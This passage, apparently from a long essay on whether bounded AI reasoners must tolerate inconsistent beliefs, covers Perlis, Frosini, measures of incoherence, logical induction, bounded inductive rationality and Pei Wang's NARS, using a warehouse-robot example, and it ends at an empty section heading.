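The argument depends on the list of past default conclusions. David Israel argued in 1980 that a sensible reasoner is inconsistent simply because it believes that some of its beliefs are false. Perlis shows that this belief alone does not lead to a contradiction. The reasoner would also need a complete list of its beliefs, and the claim that the list is complete would be one more belief. A list of past default conclusions is much easier to keep.

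Perlis acknowledges that the argument resembles the paradox of the preface, which the philosopher David Makinson published in 1965 and which the robot's 500 shelf records illustrated. But an author could leave the admission of error out of the preface without making the book worse, while a default reasoner needs that admission to correct itself. Perlis imagines a reasoner without it that learns Tweety is an ostrich, accepts that Tweety cannot fly, and does not know why it thought otherwise.

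He also tests three formal systems for default reasoning. Adding the fact that defaults can fail makes Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle's non-monotonic logic inconsistent. In John McCarthy's circumscription, which minimises the number of exceptions, the statement that some bird cannot fly prevents the conclusion that Tweety can, because Tweety might be the exception. Raymond Reiter's default logic stays consistent, but applying it to the zookeeper's birds one at a time gives the conclusion that the first 999 can fly and the last one cannot, so the result depends on the order of the list.

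One reply is that the zookeeper only thinks it very likely that each bird can fly, rather than believing it outright. Perlis defines belief with this reply in mind. If I check the bus times in case my car is gone, I believe only that it is probably where I parked it. If I plan my journey without considering that it might be gone, I believe that it is there, even if I would admit to some doubt.

But the zookeeper's behaviour, like the shelf records, also fits coherent credences. If he has a credence of 0.99 that each bird can fly, independently of the others, he will keep every cage shut and not call the vet for any one bird. His credence that all 1,000 can fly is only about 0.00004, so he has good reason to worry when the vet is late. Perlis's theorem therefore applies to agents that plan with plain statements, and an agent that plans with probabilities throughout can avoid it. But such an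 agent has to do the kind of inference that Cooper proved hard, which may take a lot of computation. An agent with little time may do better to jump to conclusions and accept that some of them will conflict.

Perlis wants an agent that notices a contradiction to question the beliefs involved, not to leave every contradiction in place. In an example from his later paper, a man sees what looks like his wife's car drive past while he believes her car is at the garage. His beliefs briefly conflict, until he reads the number plate. Perlis objects to holding each new report in a buffer until the agent has checked it, because the agent needs its existing beliefs to judge the report, while the report is also evidence against those beliefs. Often the agent notices that the report or the beliefs need checking only because they conflict.

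### Frosini's theorem

In *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, Frosini (2008) proves a theorem that he summarises as "Any sufficiently intelligent entity must be contradictory." The entity is part of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that hold 0 or 1 and change step by step under a fixed rule. An observer looks at the grid and sees the entity and its environment each in one of a finite number of states. The entity's intelligence is the number of steps after the first for which the observer continues to see it. The entity is contradictory if the observer twice sees it and its environment in the same states, but sees the entity do different things next.

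Suppose a supervisor can tell only whether the robot is moving, loading or charging, and whether corridor B is open or closed. That gives 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. If the robot has an intelligence above 6, the supervisor must see some combination twice. If each combination always led to the same next one, the robot would then loop forever. But the theorem assumes that the robot has a finite life, so at some point the same combination must lead to something different. It also assumes that the environment looks deterministic to the observer, so the difference must be in what the robot does.

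The proof is correct, but the result depends heavily on the definitions. An ordinary wall clock can be contradictory in this sense. An observer who sees only the hands can distinguish 720 positions, one for each minute in twelve hours. Suppose the clock runs for a year until its battery is flat, and the observer counts a stopped clock as gone. In its last minute the hands are where they have been hundreds of times before, but this time the clock stops, and so counts as gone, instead of moving on. An observer who could also measure the battery's charge precisely enough would see no contradiction in the same clock.

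Frosini anticipates objections of this kind and considers the example of a pendulum. He replies that a human observer would judge its intelligence by imagining challenges, such as someone stopping or destroying it, which it would immediately fail. He concludes that the right model is the one in the observer's mind. He also accepts that contradiction depends on the observer. Someone who knows little about Wittgenstein may think he simply contradicted himself when he rejected his own early work, while an expert may be able to explain why he rejected it.

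In his view, the logician's idea of contradiction is a special case of his own. He describes a machine that searches for proofs in an inconsistent theory and writes "true" when it proves a certain statement and "false" when it proves the negation. An observer will see it give both answers to the same question. But an agent whose world model is consistent can also appear contradictory, as when the robot changes its route because of a low battery that its supervisor cannot see. The theorem shows that an observer with a limited view will eventually fail to predict a long-lived agent, but not that the agent has inconsistent beliefs.

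Frosini's computer experiments have a similar weakness. In one, 1,000 players each met the same 20 people, and at each meeting a player either cooperated or did not. The probability of switching between meetings was set so that about half the players never switched. In all 100 runs, the winner was someone who had switched. But players who never switched could get only two possible totals, one for always cooperating and one for never cooperating. The other players' totals varied much more, so one of them was likely to have the highest total even if switching gave no advantage on average.

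### A standard that no agent can meet

If no agent can ensure that all its beliefs are consistent, consistency may not be the right standard. Cherniak (1983) criticised philosophers for idealising the memory of the agents they write about, and proposed a theory of minimal rationality in place of ideal rationality. Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, also argues for a standard that real agents can meet. Pei Wang includes the shortage of knowledge and computing time in his definition of intelligence.

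The instruction "check that all your beliefs are consistent before you act" is clearly bad, because an agent that followed it might never act. But consistency can still be a standard for comparing sets of beliefs. Nobody can measure a corridor's length exactly, yet the exact length still determines which of two measurements is better. Similarly, Joyce's accuracy argument implies that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are better for the robot than 0.6 and 0.6, whether or not it has time to work this out.

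The comparison with length is less convincing for an agent that repairs its beliefs one at a time. Suppose the robot notices that its map and log conflict and deletes the log entry, even though the corridor is closed. Its records are now consistent, but it is more likely to drive into a closed corridor. Becoming more consistent can therefore make an agent do worse, so even if perfect coherence is the right ideal, we need a further argument to show that approximate coherence is worth having.

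## Coherence as an ideal to approach

Many philosophers accept that no real agent is fully coherent, but still think an agent should be as coherent as its limits allow. On this view, the robot's credences of 0.6 that corridor B is open and 0.6 that it is closed are a fault, and credences of 0.55 in each would be a smaller fault. Supporters of this view need a way to measure incoherence, and they have to show that an agent benefits from reducing it even if some always remains.

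### Measuring incoherence

One measure of incoherence is the distance from an agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. For the robot, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, at a straight-line distance of about 0.14. Credences of 0.55 and 0.55 are half as far from them.

Another measure uses the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book. This loss grows with the size of the tickets, so the robot loses $0.20 on a pair of $1 tickets and $20 on a pair of $100 tickets, though its credences are the same. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) therefore divides the loss by the amount that one side has to set aside to cover its bets. The robot pays $0.60 for each $1 ticket, so it has $1.20 at risk and loses a sixth of it. Its opponent has $0.40 at risk on each ticket, or $0.80 in all, and dividing by that amount gives a rate of a quarter. *Measures of incoherence*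 (2002), by the same three statisticians, adds a neutral measure that divides by the money both sides put up, here $2, which gives a tenth. For this pair of tickets, each of the three rates falls to zero only when the two credences sum to 1.

### Which way to move

The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that agents who cannot be coherent should be approximately coherent. Earlier research had linked approximate coherence to better accuracy and to smaller betting losses, but had not settled whether a single change to an agent's credences could bring both benefits. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel shows in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* that incoherent credences can always be nudged towards coherence in a way that guarantees both, though Konek thinks the argument needs a small change.

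Other nudges towards coherence carry no such guarantee. Here are four pairs of credences for the robot, with the credence in "open" first:

| Credences | Distance from coherence | Guaranteed loss per dollar the robot risks | Squared error if open | Squared error if closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.14 | $0.17 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.07 | $0.09 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.07 | $0.09 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
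| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | $0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55 reduces the error whether the corridor is open or closed. Moving to 0.3 and 0.6 reduces incoherence by the same amount on both measures, but raises the error from 0.52 to 0.85 if the corridor is open.

The difference follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The robot's squared error is the squared distance from its credences to the line of coherent credences, plus the squared distance along that line to the truth. Moving the credences straight towards the line reduces the first part without changing the second, so it helps in both cases. Moving them along the line brings them closer to one end and further from the other, so the robot needs evidence about the corridor to know which end to approach.

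Even a complete repair can go wrong in this way. If the robot keeps 0.6 for "open" and lowers "closed" to 0.4, its probabilities are coherent, but its error rises to 0.72 if the corridor is closed. The only coherent pairs sure to have a lower error than the original 0.6 and 0.6 are those within about 0.01 of 0.5 and 0.5.

The robot's plain records in its map and log are harder to repair safely. Suppose a stored statement counts as a credence of 1, and its denial as a credence of 0 unless that is stored too. The robot then has a credence of 1 both that the corridor is open and that it is closed, which gives an error of 1 in either case. If it deletes the log entry and keeps the map's, its credences are 1 and 0, and the error is 0 if the corridor is open and 2 if it is closed. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have an error of 0.5 in both cases, but a robot that can only store or delete statements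 cannot adopt them. It can delete both records and have no view, or keep one and risk an error of 2.

The robot can repair one broken law at a time, provided that it makes the smallest change that satisfies the law. It does not need to find the nearest coherent set, which is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem when many credences are connected. Suppose it also has a credence of 0.58 that corridor B is open and lit. Changing its first two credences to 0.5 and 0.5 creates a new fault, because it is now more confident that the corridor is open and lit than that it is open. Its total squared error still falls by 0.02, whatever the state of the corridor. This is because the restored law holds in every possible state, so the smallest change that restores it brings the credences closer to the truth in all of them. An agent with little time can therefore become more accurate by repairing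 each fault it finds, even if it never finds the rest.

Babic objects that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck. A robot with credences of 0.9 that the corridor is open and 0.2 that it is closed is more incoherent than a robot with credences of 0.3 and 0.65. The first robot is far more accurate than the second if the corridor is open, but far less accurate if it is closed. This objection doesn't affect De Bona and Staffel's result, which compares an agent's credences with others the same agent could adopt. However, their result gives no reason to expect the more coherent of two AI systems to be more accurate.

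An incoherent agent also has to learn from evidence before it has finished its repairs, but the standard updating rule is not defined for it. Suppose the robot with credences of 0.6 in both "open" and "closed" sees that the map shows the corridor as open, and uses the same likelihoods of 95 and 50 percent as before. If it uses both credences, its new credence in "open" is about 0.66. If it keeps 0.6 for "open" and derives 0.4 for "closed", the result is about 0.74. If it keeps 0.6 for "closed" and derives 0.4 for "open", the result is about 0.56. For a coherent agent, all three calculations agree. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) extends a Dutch book argument for the standard rule to obtain a condition that any agent's plan for learning should meet, even if its starting credences are incoherent.

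### The trouble with a digit of pi

Distance from coherence works badly as a standard for mathematical claims. Nobody can compute the decimal digit of pi at position 10^100, so a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits seems sensible. These credences sum to 1 but are incoherent, because the digit is a matter of logic and coherence requires a credence of 1 in the correct digit and 0 in the others. Advising an agent to get closer to coherence then amounts to advising it to find the digit. An agent that picks a digit at random and becomes certain of it has a one-in-ten chance of being perfectly coherent, but its average squared error is 1.8, compared with 0.9 for an agent that gives each digit a credence of 0.1.

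*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that nobody should expect estimates from limited computation to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. Leonard Savage had already recognized this difficulty. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) describes his challenge as how to represent uncertainty so that an agent can learn just by thinking or computing. It proposes the rate of guaranteed loss as a guide.

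In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider only opponents with limited computing time, since an opponent who knew the digit could always win. They ask what credences would protect an agent from such opponents.

### Credences as market prices

The theory has a source of proofs and a market. Each day the source publishes a finite list of proved statements, and the list only grows. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in its language, and a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a statement is the reasoner's credence in it, so a price of $0.75 is a credence of 0.75.

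A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which statements to buy or sell. It can see all prices up to and including that day's. Its running time on day n must be at most polynomial in n, growing no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Its orders must also change smoothly with the prices, so a tiny price change never makes it jump from buying to selling.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to statements that fits the proofs published so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all these assignments, its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains have no limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

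Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader might lose everything it has spent. Afterwards, every share it owns is worth $1, and the trader makes $0.50 a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If the source proves that at least one of two statements is true, and their prices are $0.20 and $0.30, a trader can spend $5 on ten shares of each, which are guaranteed to be worth at least $10 in total. This works even if neither statement can be proved on its own.

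Suppose the claim on each day n is that the digit of pi at position 10^n is a 7. The claim is quick to write down, but as far as anyone knows, no polynomial-time program can predict whether it is true better than chance. If the market keeps pricing these claims at $0.05, a trader can buy a share, wait for the source to settle the claim, and then buy another. About one share in ten pays $1, so the trader gains $0.05 per share on average. Holding only one unsettled share at a time limits its possible losses, while its gains grow without end. If the price stays at $0.20, a trader can profit by selling. The price of the day's claim must therefore approach $0.10. The price of any one of these claims later moves to $0 or $1, because the source eventually computes that digit. If there were a fast method of predicting the digits, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to follow its predictions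 instead.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, gives the general argument that a trader could exploit any pattern that is quick to identify and that the prices never come to reflect. In particular, if a fast program can list theorems, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the proofs take far longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

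Each price converges to a limit, and these limiting prices obey the laws of probability, though the prices on any given day may violate them. If the limiting price of "P or Q" differed by $0.02 from the sum of the limiting prices of P and Q, after the source had proved that P and Q cannot both be true, a trader could profit every day without risk by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one. Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement by itself, because a reasoner could meet it for provable claims by giving absurd credences until a proof appeared and then correcting them. The theory is valuable for how much the prices improve before the proofs arrive.

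Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by describing one. Their program goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders, adding more each day, limits each one's possible losses and combines them into a single trader. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^-n dollars on day n, whatever is true. Such prices exist because the trader's orders change smoothly with the price, so between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. The combined trader's total gains stay below $1, so it never exploits the market. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too, so none can.

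### No promise for any particular day

Nobody could run this program as a working reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" but give no exact figure, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and candidate prices. They compare logical induction to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which cannot be computed but has influenced practical methods for combining forecasts from many predictors. They also note that the program cannot be directed at a particular question, so a user who wanted a credence in one conjecture would have to wait while it worked on everything else.

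More computing power would not provide the missing deadlines. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can work out, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price will stay within that margin of $1. Such a program would let us decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do for a theory that includes enough arithmetic. We would wait for either a proof or a day when the statement's price was lower than a theorem's price could be on that day. One of these would always happen, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1.

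The definition of exploitation also places no limit on how badly a logical inductor can do at first. If a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 for a million days and then behaves well, the daily buyer makes a large but finite profit, so the market still counts as a logical inductor. A designer therefore can't use the definition alone to predict how coherent a robot will be after a month of operation. *ARCHES* similarly notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks.

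### Judging advice by its record

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. An agent faces one choice after another. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward. The set might contain every hypothesis computable within some time limit.

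The agent is rational in this sense if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendation from time to time and keeping a running total of the rewards minus the promises. The agent may ignore the hypothesis forever only if this total falls without limit.

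They illustrate this with bets on distant binary digits of pi. In each round the agent can take either a bet that pays the value of a digit (0 or 1) or a sure payment that varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Because following it always earns what it promises, the agent cannot ignore it forever, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent cannot predict the digits, following this hypothesis earns 0.5 on average, which is more than it promises, so the estimate must also be at least about 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of the two amounts on average. To do that, it must take the bet when the sure payment is below 0.5 and the sure payment when it is above 0.5, in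 all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if some option always guarantees a certain reward, the agent learns to get at least that much on average. It therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit, though it may accept some while learning. They say that no theory could tell an agent the best way to spend, for example, ten hours of computing time on any given problem.

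The bounded agent can also handle a choice that defeats an ideal agent, meaning one that knows every logical fact. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An ideal agent would know which option its program was going to pick. If it knew it would take the first, it would see that the second was worth 1 and take that instead. If it knew it would take the second, it would see that the second was worth 0 and take the first, so either way it would contradict its own prediction. The bounded agent learns that taking the first option pays 0.5 and taking the second pays 0.

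This agent does not need a credence in every claim, and its hypotheses can contradict each other. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one. One hypothesis, based on the map, recommends corridor B and predicts a reward of 0.9. Another, based on the log, recommends the ramp and predicts 0.8. If corridor B gets the robot there on time in only 30 percent of tests, the map hypothesis's record falls by an average of 0.6 per test, and the robot can go on using the ramp without deciding whether the map or the log is correct.

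The tests are a serious weakness of the theory. A hypothesis that recommends driving off the edge of the loading dock and always predicts a reward of 1 will keep outbidding any realistic estimate, so the agent must go on testing it forever, though less and less often. The theory also considers only the reward from the present choice, not that choice's effect on later ones. It suits decisions that recur often and in which mistakes do little harm.

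### How much this concedes to tolerance

Supporters of approximate coherence concede that a capable agent will always be incoherent, and that it can still reason well. Logical induction allows incoherence to persist as long as no fast trader can make unlimited money from it. Anyone who wants a robot to keep working despite undiscovered conflicts in its records can accept these claims.

They do not concede that an agent may permanently leave a known conflict in its credences. If the robot kept paying $1.20 for a pair of tickets worth $1, a very simple trader could exploit it. De Bona and Staffel's result also gives the robot a reason to correct the fault now, because the smallest repair is sure to make it more accurate. This is a good answer to the claim that coherence is irrelevant to agents that can never reach it. The gain may still be too small to justify the computing time, as it was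 for the robot's audit.

The answer is weaker when the agent has to accept contradictory statements as given. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that their source of proofs is consistent. Suppose it published both "corridor B is open" and "corridor B is not open". From that day on, no assignment of true and false would fit everything it had published, so there would be no way to value a trader's holdings. No trader could then count as exploiting the market, and any prices would satisfy the definition. A designer can avoid this by having the source publish "the map shows the corridor as open" instead, as the robot did when it weighed the map against the log. But someone then has to estimate how reliable each source is, and a general AI that learns from millions of documents would need such estimates for sources that nobody has checked.

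## Pei Wang's case for reasoning without a consistent belief set

Logical induction fails if its source of proofs produces a contradiction. Some AI researchers think a general AI should expect contradictions from its sources and from its own reasoning, and should be able to keep reasoning despite them. Minsky (1974) made an early case for this in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*. He proposed that minds store knowledge in "frames", sets of expectations about a familiar kind of situation, such as a living room or a child's birthday party. In an appendix, he explained why he had not used formal logic.

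One of Minsky's complaints was that axioms can only add conclusions. Suppose the warehouse robot has the rule that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. This works for two or three steps, but applied along a row of 500 shelves, it implies that the first shelf is near the last. A person would eventually stop applying the rule. Minsky thought that a logical system could not learn when to stop, because it keeps its facts separate from its rules of inference. He also told the story of a mathematician who was warned that one more step in his proof would lead to a paradox and replied that he would not take that step.

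Minsky concluded that consistency is not "necessary or even desirable in a developing intelligent system". He thought that no one is ever completely consistent, and that what matters is how a thinker handles conflicts and learns from mistakes. He was also unimpressed by completeness, which he said any exhaustive search procedure provides.

Minsky's examples are stronger evidence against classical logic than against consistency. The default logic that Perlis later tested can withdraw a conclusion when given new information and still stay consistent. The rule about nearness is also false as stated, and a robot that stored distances in metres would not need it. Minsky did not supply a procedure for handling conflicts. The computer scientist Pei Wang has been working on one since the early 1990s.

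### Never enough knowledge or time

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, divide this condition into three requirements. The system has fixed processing power and storage. It works in real time, so problems can arrive at any moment and an answer may lose value while the system works on it. It is also open, meaning it accepts any content in a format it can read.

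An open system may at any time learn something that conflicts with its beliefs. Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, infers that none of those beliefs can be an axiom, meaning a statement that new experience cannot challenge. He named his system NARS, for "non-axiomatic reasoning system". In NARS, the truth of a statement is the degree to which the system's experience supports it, not whether it matches the facts.

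*Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) explains that Wang's logic starts from an ideal reasoner with a finite set of statements and all the time it needs. This reasoner counts a statement as true if it can derive it from the set and false otherwise. Wang then drops the assumption that knowledge and time are sufficient, so statements become open to revision and have degrees of support instead of being true or false. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for NARS agents, contrasts this approach with classical logics that assume completeness and consistency.

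The shortage of time leads to inconsistency because a system that cannot consult its whole experience for every conclusion has to rely on parts of it, and different parts may support different answers. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls a set of beliefs consistent if every statement in it has only one truth value. He says that the beliefs of NARS are commonly inconsistent in this sense, because it reaches the same statement from different fragments of its experience. He thinks this is sometimes useful. An analogy, for example, works by concentrating on some experiences and ignoring others.

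This argument does not depend on Wang's definition of intelligence, since any agent that draws conclusions from samples of its memory will have the same problem. But apart from the remark about analogy, it shows only that inconsistency is a drawback of having limited resources, so the agent might still do better with less inconsistency.

### Two numbers for each belief

NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. Let w⁺ be the amount of evidence for a statement and w the total amount of evidence for and against it. Then

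- the frequency is f = w⁺/w, and
- the confidence is c = w/(w + k), where k is a constant, usually 1.

If the robot has made one trip through corridor B and found it open, its belief that the corridor is open has a frequency of 1.00 and a confidence of 0.50, written (1.00, 0.50). After nine such trips, the belief is (1.00, 0.90). More evidence brings the confidence closer to 1, but no finite amount makes it reach 1.

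Confidence measures how little the next piece of evidence can change the frequency, not the probability that a statement is true. Suppose the corridor was open on 9 of 10 trips, so the belief has a frequency of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.91. After one more trip, the frequency will be either 9/11 (0.82) or 10/11 (0.91). The interval between these two values has a width of 0.09, which is 1 minus the confidence. *NARS as an AGI*, a set of Wang's notes, treats the interval as another way to write the same belief.

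NARS also derives new beliefs, usually by combining two statements that share a term. From "robins are birds" and "birds are animals", both at (1.0, 0.9), it derives "robins are animals" at (1.0, 0.81). Generalising from an example gives lower confidence. From "Tweety is a robin" and "Tweety is yellow", NARS derives "robins are yellow" with a confidence of 0.45.

NARS will act on even weaker conclusions. In an example from Wang and colleagues' 2018 paper, it learns that Michael sold a car and then became rich. Given the goal of becoming rich, it derives the goal of selling a car, with a confidence of 0.28. The designers expect later failures to correct mistakes like this. Acting on such weak conclusions, like running the tests that Oesterheld and colleagues' agent requires, is reasonable only where mistakes do little harm.

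### How the robot comes to have two answers

Suppose corridor B was open on 9 of the robot's 10 earlier trips and on 1 of its 5 recent ones. The robot summarised each group separately, so it now has two beliefs about whether the corridor is open, (0.90, 0.91) and (0.20, 0.83).

These beliefs are inconsistent by Wang's definition. But both can be true if each is read as a report of evidence, just as the map can show the corridor as open while the log lists it as closed. Wang therefore tolerates a milder inconsistency than two stored statements that cannot both be true.

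The conflict can still do harm when the robot acts. If the robot used frequencies as betting prices, it would lose money to a bookie who asked at the right moments, as it did when its answers changed with the wording of a question. Wang does not propose using frequencies as prices, but a robot that sets off for corridor B on one belief and turns back on the other similarly wastes time.

When NARS finds two such beliefs, it adds up their evidence, which Wang calls revision. The corridor was open on 10 of 15 trips in total, so the new belief is (0.67, 0.94). Its frequency lies between the two old frequencies, closer to the one with more evidence, and its confidence is higher than either old confidence.

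The two bodies of evidence must not overlap. Suppose the fleet's control centre sends the robot a summary of the robot's own ten earlier trips. If the robot pooled this with its own count, it would have 18 open trips out of 20, and its confidence would rise from 0.91 to 0.95 without any new trips. Repeating this could bring its confidence close to 1. NARS therefore has to track where the evidence for each belief came from. If two beliefs share evidence, it chooses the better supported one, with some preference for simpler answers, instead of pooling them.

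Separate pieces of evidence may also depend on each other. The five recent trips may all have taken place during one week of repairs, in which case they are evidence of one closure, not four. The same problem affects *PCRLLM* (2025), which uses Wang's logic to combine judgments from several language models. The models rarely agree on a truth value, and even when two do, the second may add little evidence, because language models often learn from much of the same text.

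Revising a conclusion can also weaken the premises behind it. In Wang's 2021 paper, NARS has derived from three facts that Tweety is an animal, with a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.73, equivalent to about 2.7 favourable observations. It then receives a report that Tweety is not an animal, with the weight of nine observations. Pooling the two gives a frequency of 0.23 and a confidence of 0.92. The frequencies of the original facts also fall slightly, from 1.0 to 0.93 for "Tweety is a robin", 0.96 for "robins are birds" and 0.93 for "birds are animals".

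The conflict remains after the repair. NARS gives high frequencies to three statements that together imply that Tweety is an animal, but a low frequency to that conclusion. If these frequencies were credences that each statement holds without exception, the laws of probability would require a credence of at least 0.82 in the conclusion, because the chances that the statements are false add up to only 0.18. Wang would answer that frequencies summarise evidence and are not credences. In that case Tweety may just be a strange robin, but the robot needs some other way to decide what to do about Tweety.

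### Priority and forgetting

NARS revises two beliefs only if it processes them together. It gives every concept, task and belief a priority, based on factors such as how useful the item has been and how relevant it is to the current situation. In each working cycle, it picks a concept, then a task and a belief within that concept, and applies whatever rules fit. It makes each choice at random but favours items with high priority. Each store of items has a fixed capacity, and when a new item arrives at a full store, NARS deletes the item with the lowest priority.

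This means NARS does not have to check all its beliefs against one another, which would be impossible. It can stop at any time and give the best answer it has found. But it is not guaranteed to find any particular conflict, and it may delete a belief it later needs. Wang accepts that it may give different answers to the same question asked twice. A supervisor who wants to know why the robot took the ramp on Monday and the corridor on Tuesday may have to reconstruct what it recalled each day.

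### When the corridor has changed

The pooled belief of (0.67, 0.94) is a poor guide if something happened to corridor B after the tenth trip. The recent trips suggest that the corridor is now usually closed, but pooling makes the robot expect it to be open, and with more confidence than before. If the corridor stays closed, the robot needs six more failed trips before the frequency drops below 0.5. With a history of 900 open trips out of 1,000, it would need more than 800.

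Minsky warned in the same paper that "A Number cannot reflect the considerations that formed it." A frequency of 0.67 is the same whether the closures came first, last or scattered among the open trips. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang admits a related weakness. As evidence accumulates, NARS becomes less sensitive to each new piece. A user can cancel a belief by giving the system equally strong evidence against it, but this increases the total evidence and makes the next change harder.

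NARS has two main ways to handle this. Wang's logic can attach a time stamp to an event's truth value, so "corridor B was open at nine this morning" can stay separate from a general belief about the corridor. NARS can also lower the confidence of one of its own beliefs, through an operation called evidence disqualification. The table shows what would happen if the robot cut the confidence of its earlier belief to 0.50, the confidence that a single trip would give it.

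| Evidence | Total weight in trips | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trips | 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Recent trips | 5 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| All trips pooled | 15 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Pooled after the robot doubts its earlier belief | 6 | 0.32 | 0.86 |

The last row makes much more sense if the corridor has changed. If it has not, and the robot only had a run of bad luck, the robot has thrown away good evidence. Wang and colleagues have given NARS operations for responding to change, but they expect it to learn from experience when to use them, which requires it to recognise that something has changed.

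### The dispute with Bayesianism

Bayesians would represent the robot's belief as a probability and update it by the standard rule. Wang (1993) objects in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* that a probability distribution alone does not contain the information needed for revision. He writes in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, "It takes two numbers to properly measure evidential support for a belief".

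Suppose one robot has found corridor B open on 1 of 2 trips and another has found it open on 500 of 1,000. Both might have a credence of 0.5 that it will be open next time. Each then makes one more trip and finds it open. The first robot's frequency rises to 0.67, while the second's hardly changes. Someone who knew only the two credences could not have predicted this difference.

Bayesians can reply that they store more than that number. A Bayesian robot can spread its credence over every possible rate, from 0 to 1, at which the corridor is open. If it starts with all rates equally likely and then finds the corridor open on 9 of 10 trips, its credence that the corridor will be open next time is 10/12, or 0.83. After all 15 trips, that credence is 11/17, or 0.65. For this, the robot only has to store the number of trips and the number on which the corridor was open, which are Wang's w and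 w⁺. In this simple case, pooling the evidence and Bayesian updating use nearly the same arithmetic, and both assume that the rate has not changed.

Wang's more important objection is about what a Bayesian agent can learn. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* distinguishes a probability's explicit conditions, which the agent can learn later by applying Bayes' theorem, from its implicit conditions, which are whatever went into the probability distribution at the start. Wang argues that only some implicit conditions can be turned into explicit ones, so Bayes' theorem can revise beliefs only "with very strong restrictions". Wang (2004) says in *The limitation of Bayesianism* that people have underestimated this problem because they confuse the two kinds of condition.

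In the changed-corridor example, a designer could give the robot a starting credence of 0.1 that the corridor's rate of being open changed after the tenth trip, and have it treat all values of the old and new rates as equally likely. The robot's record is about 15 times as probable with a change as without one, so its credence in a change rises to about 0.62. Its credence that the corridor will be open next time is then about 0.42, which is more cautious than NARS's 0.67, and the robot reaches it without separately deciding to doubt the old evidence.

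But the designer had to think of the change in advance. If the robot had started with a credence of 0 in a change, Bayes' theorem would have kept it at 0 after any number of closed trips. Wang is right that updating by Bayes' theorem alone cannot add a possibility that the agent left out. NARS can at least accept a report that uses new terms and start to collect evidence about it. Neither approach explains how an agent should come up with the right new possibility.

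Many Bayesians also allow more than the version of Bayesianism Wang criticizes. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, calls himself a Bayesian but notes that some definitions of the word would exclude him. He is known for a rule for learning from uncertain evidence. Suppose the robot glimpses what may be a barrier, and its credence in a barrier rises from 0.1 to 0.7. If its credence that the corridor is open is 0.05 given a barrier and 0.95 given none, the rule lowers its overall credence in "open" from 0.86 to 0.32. The 0.7 is an input to the rule, though, so a robot with two conflicting reports can't use the rule to work out what that new credence should be.

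Another option is to leave some probabilities undetermined. *Probabilistic Belief Change* (2013) argues that partly determined probabilities can represent both ignorance and uncertainty. A robot that has never seen corridor B could then have no exact credence about it, rather than the same credence of 0.5 as a robot that has made a thousand trips there.

Wang also disagrees with Bayesians about what makes a conclusion reasonable. In *NARS as an AGI*, he says that a conclusion in such a system is valid if the available evidence supports it. A limited agent can meet this standard, but the standard is weak because it gives no guarantee about future errors or losses, even in the long run. Logical induction provides such guarantees, but it requires more computation than any real system could perform.

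### What NARS programs have achieved

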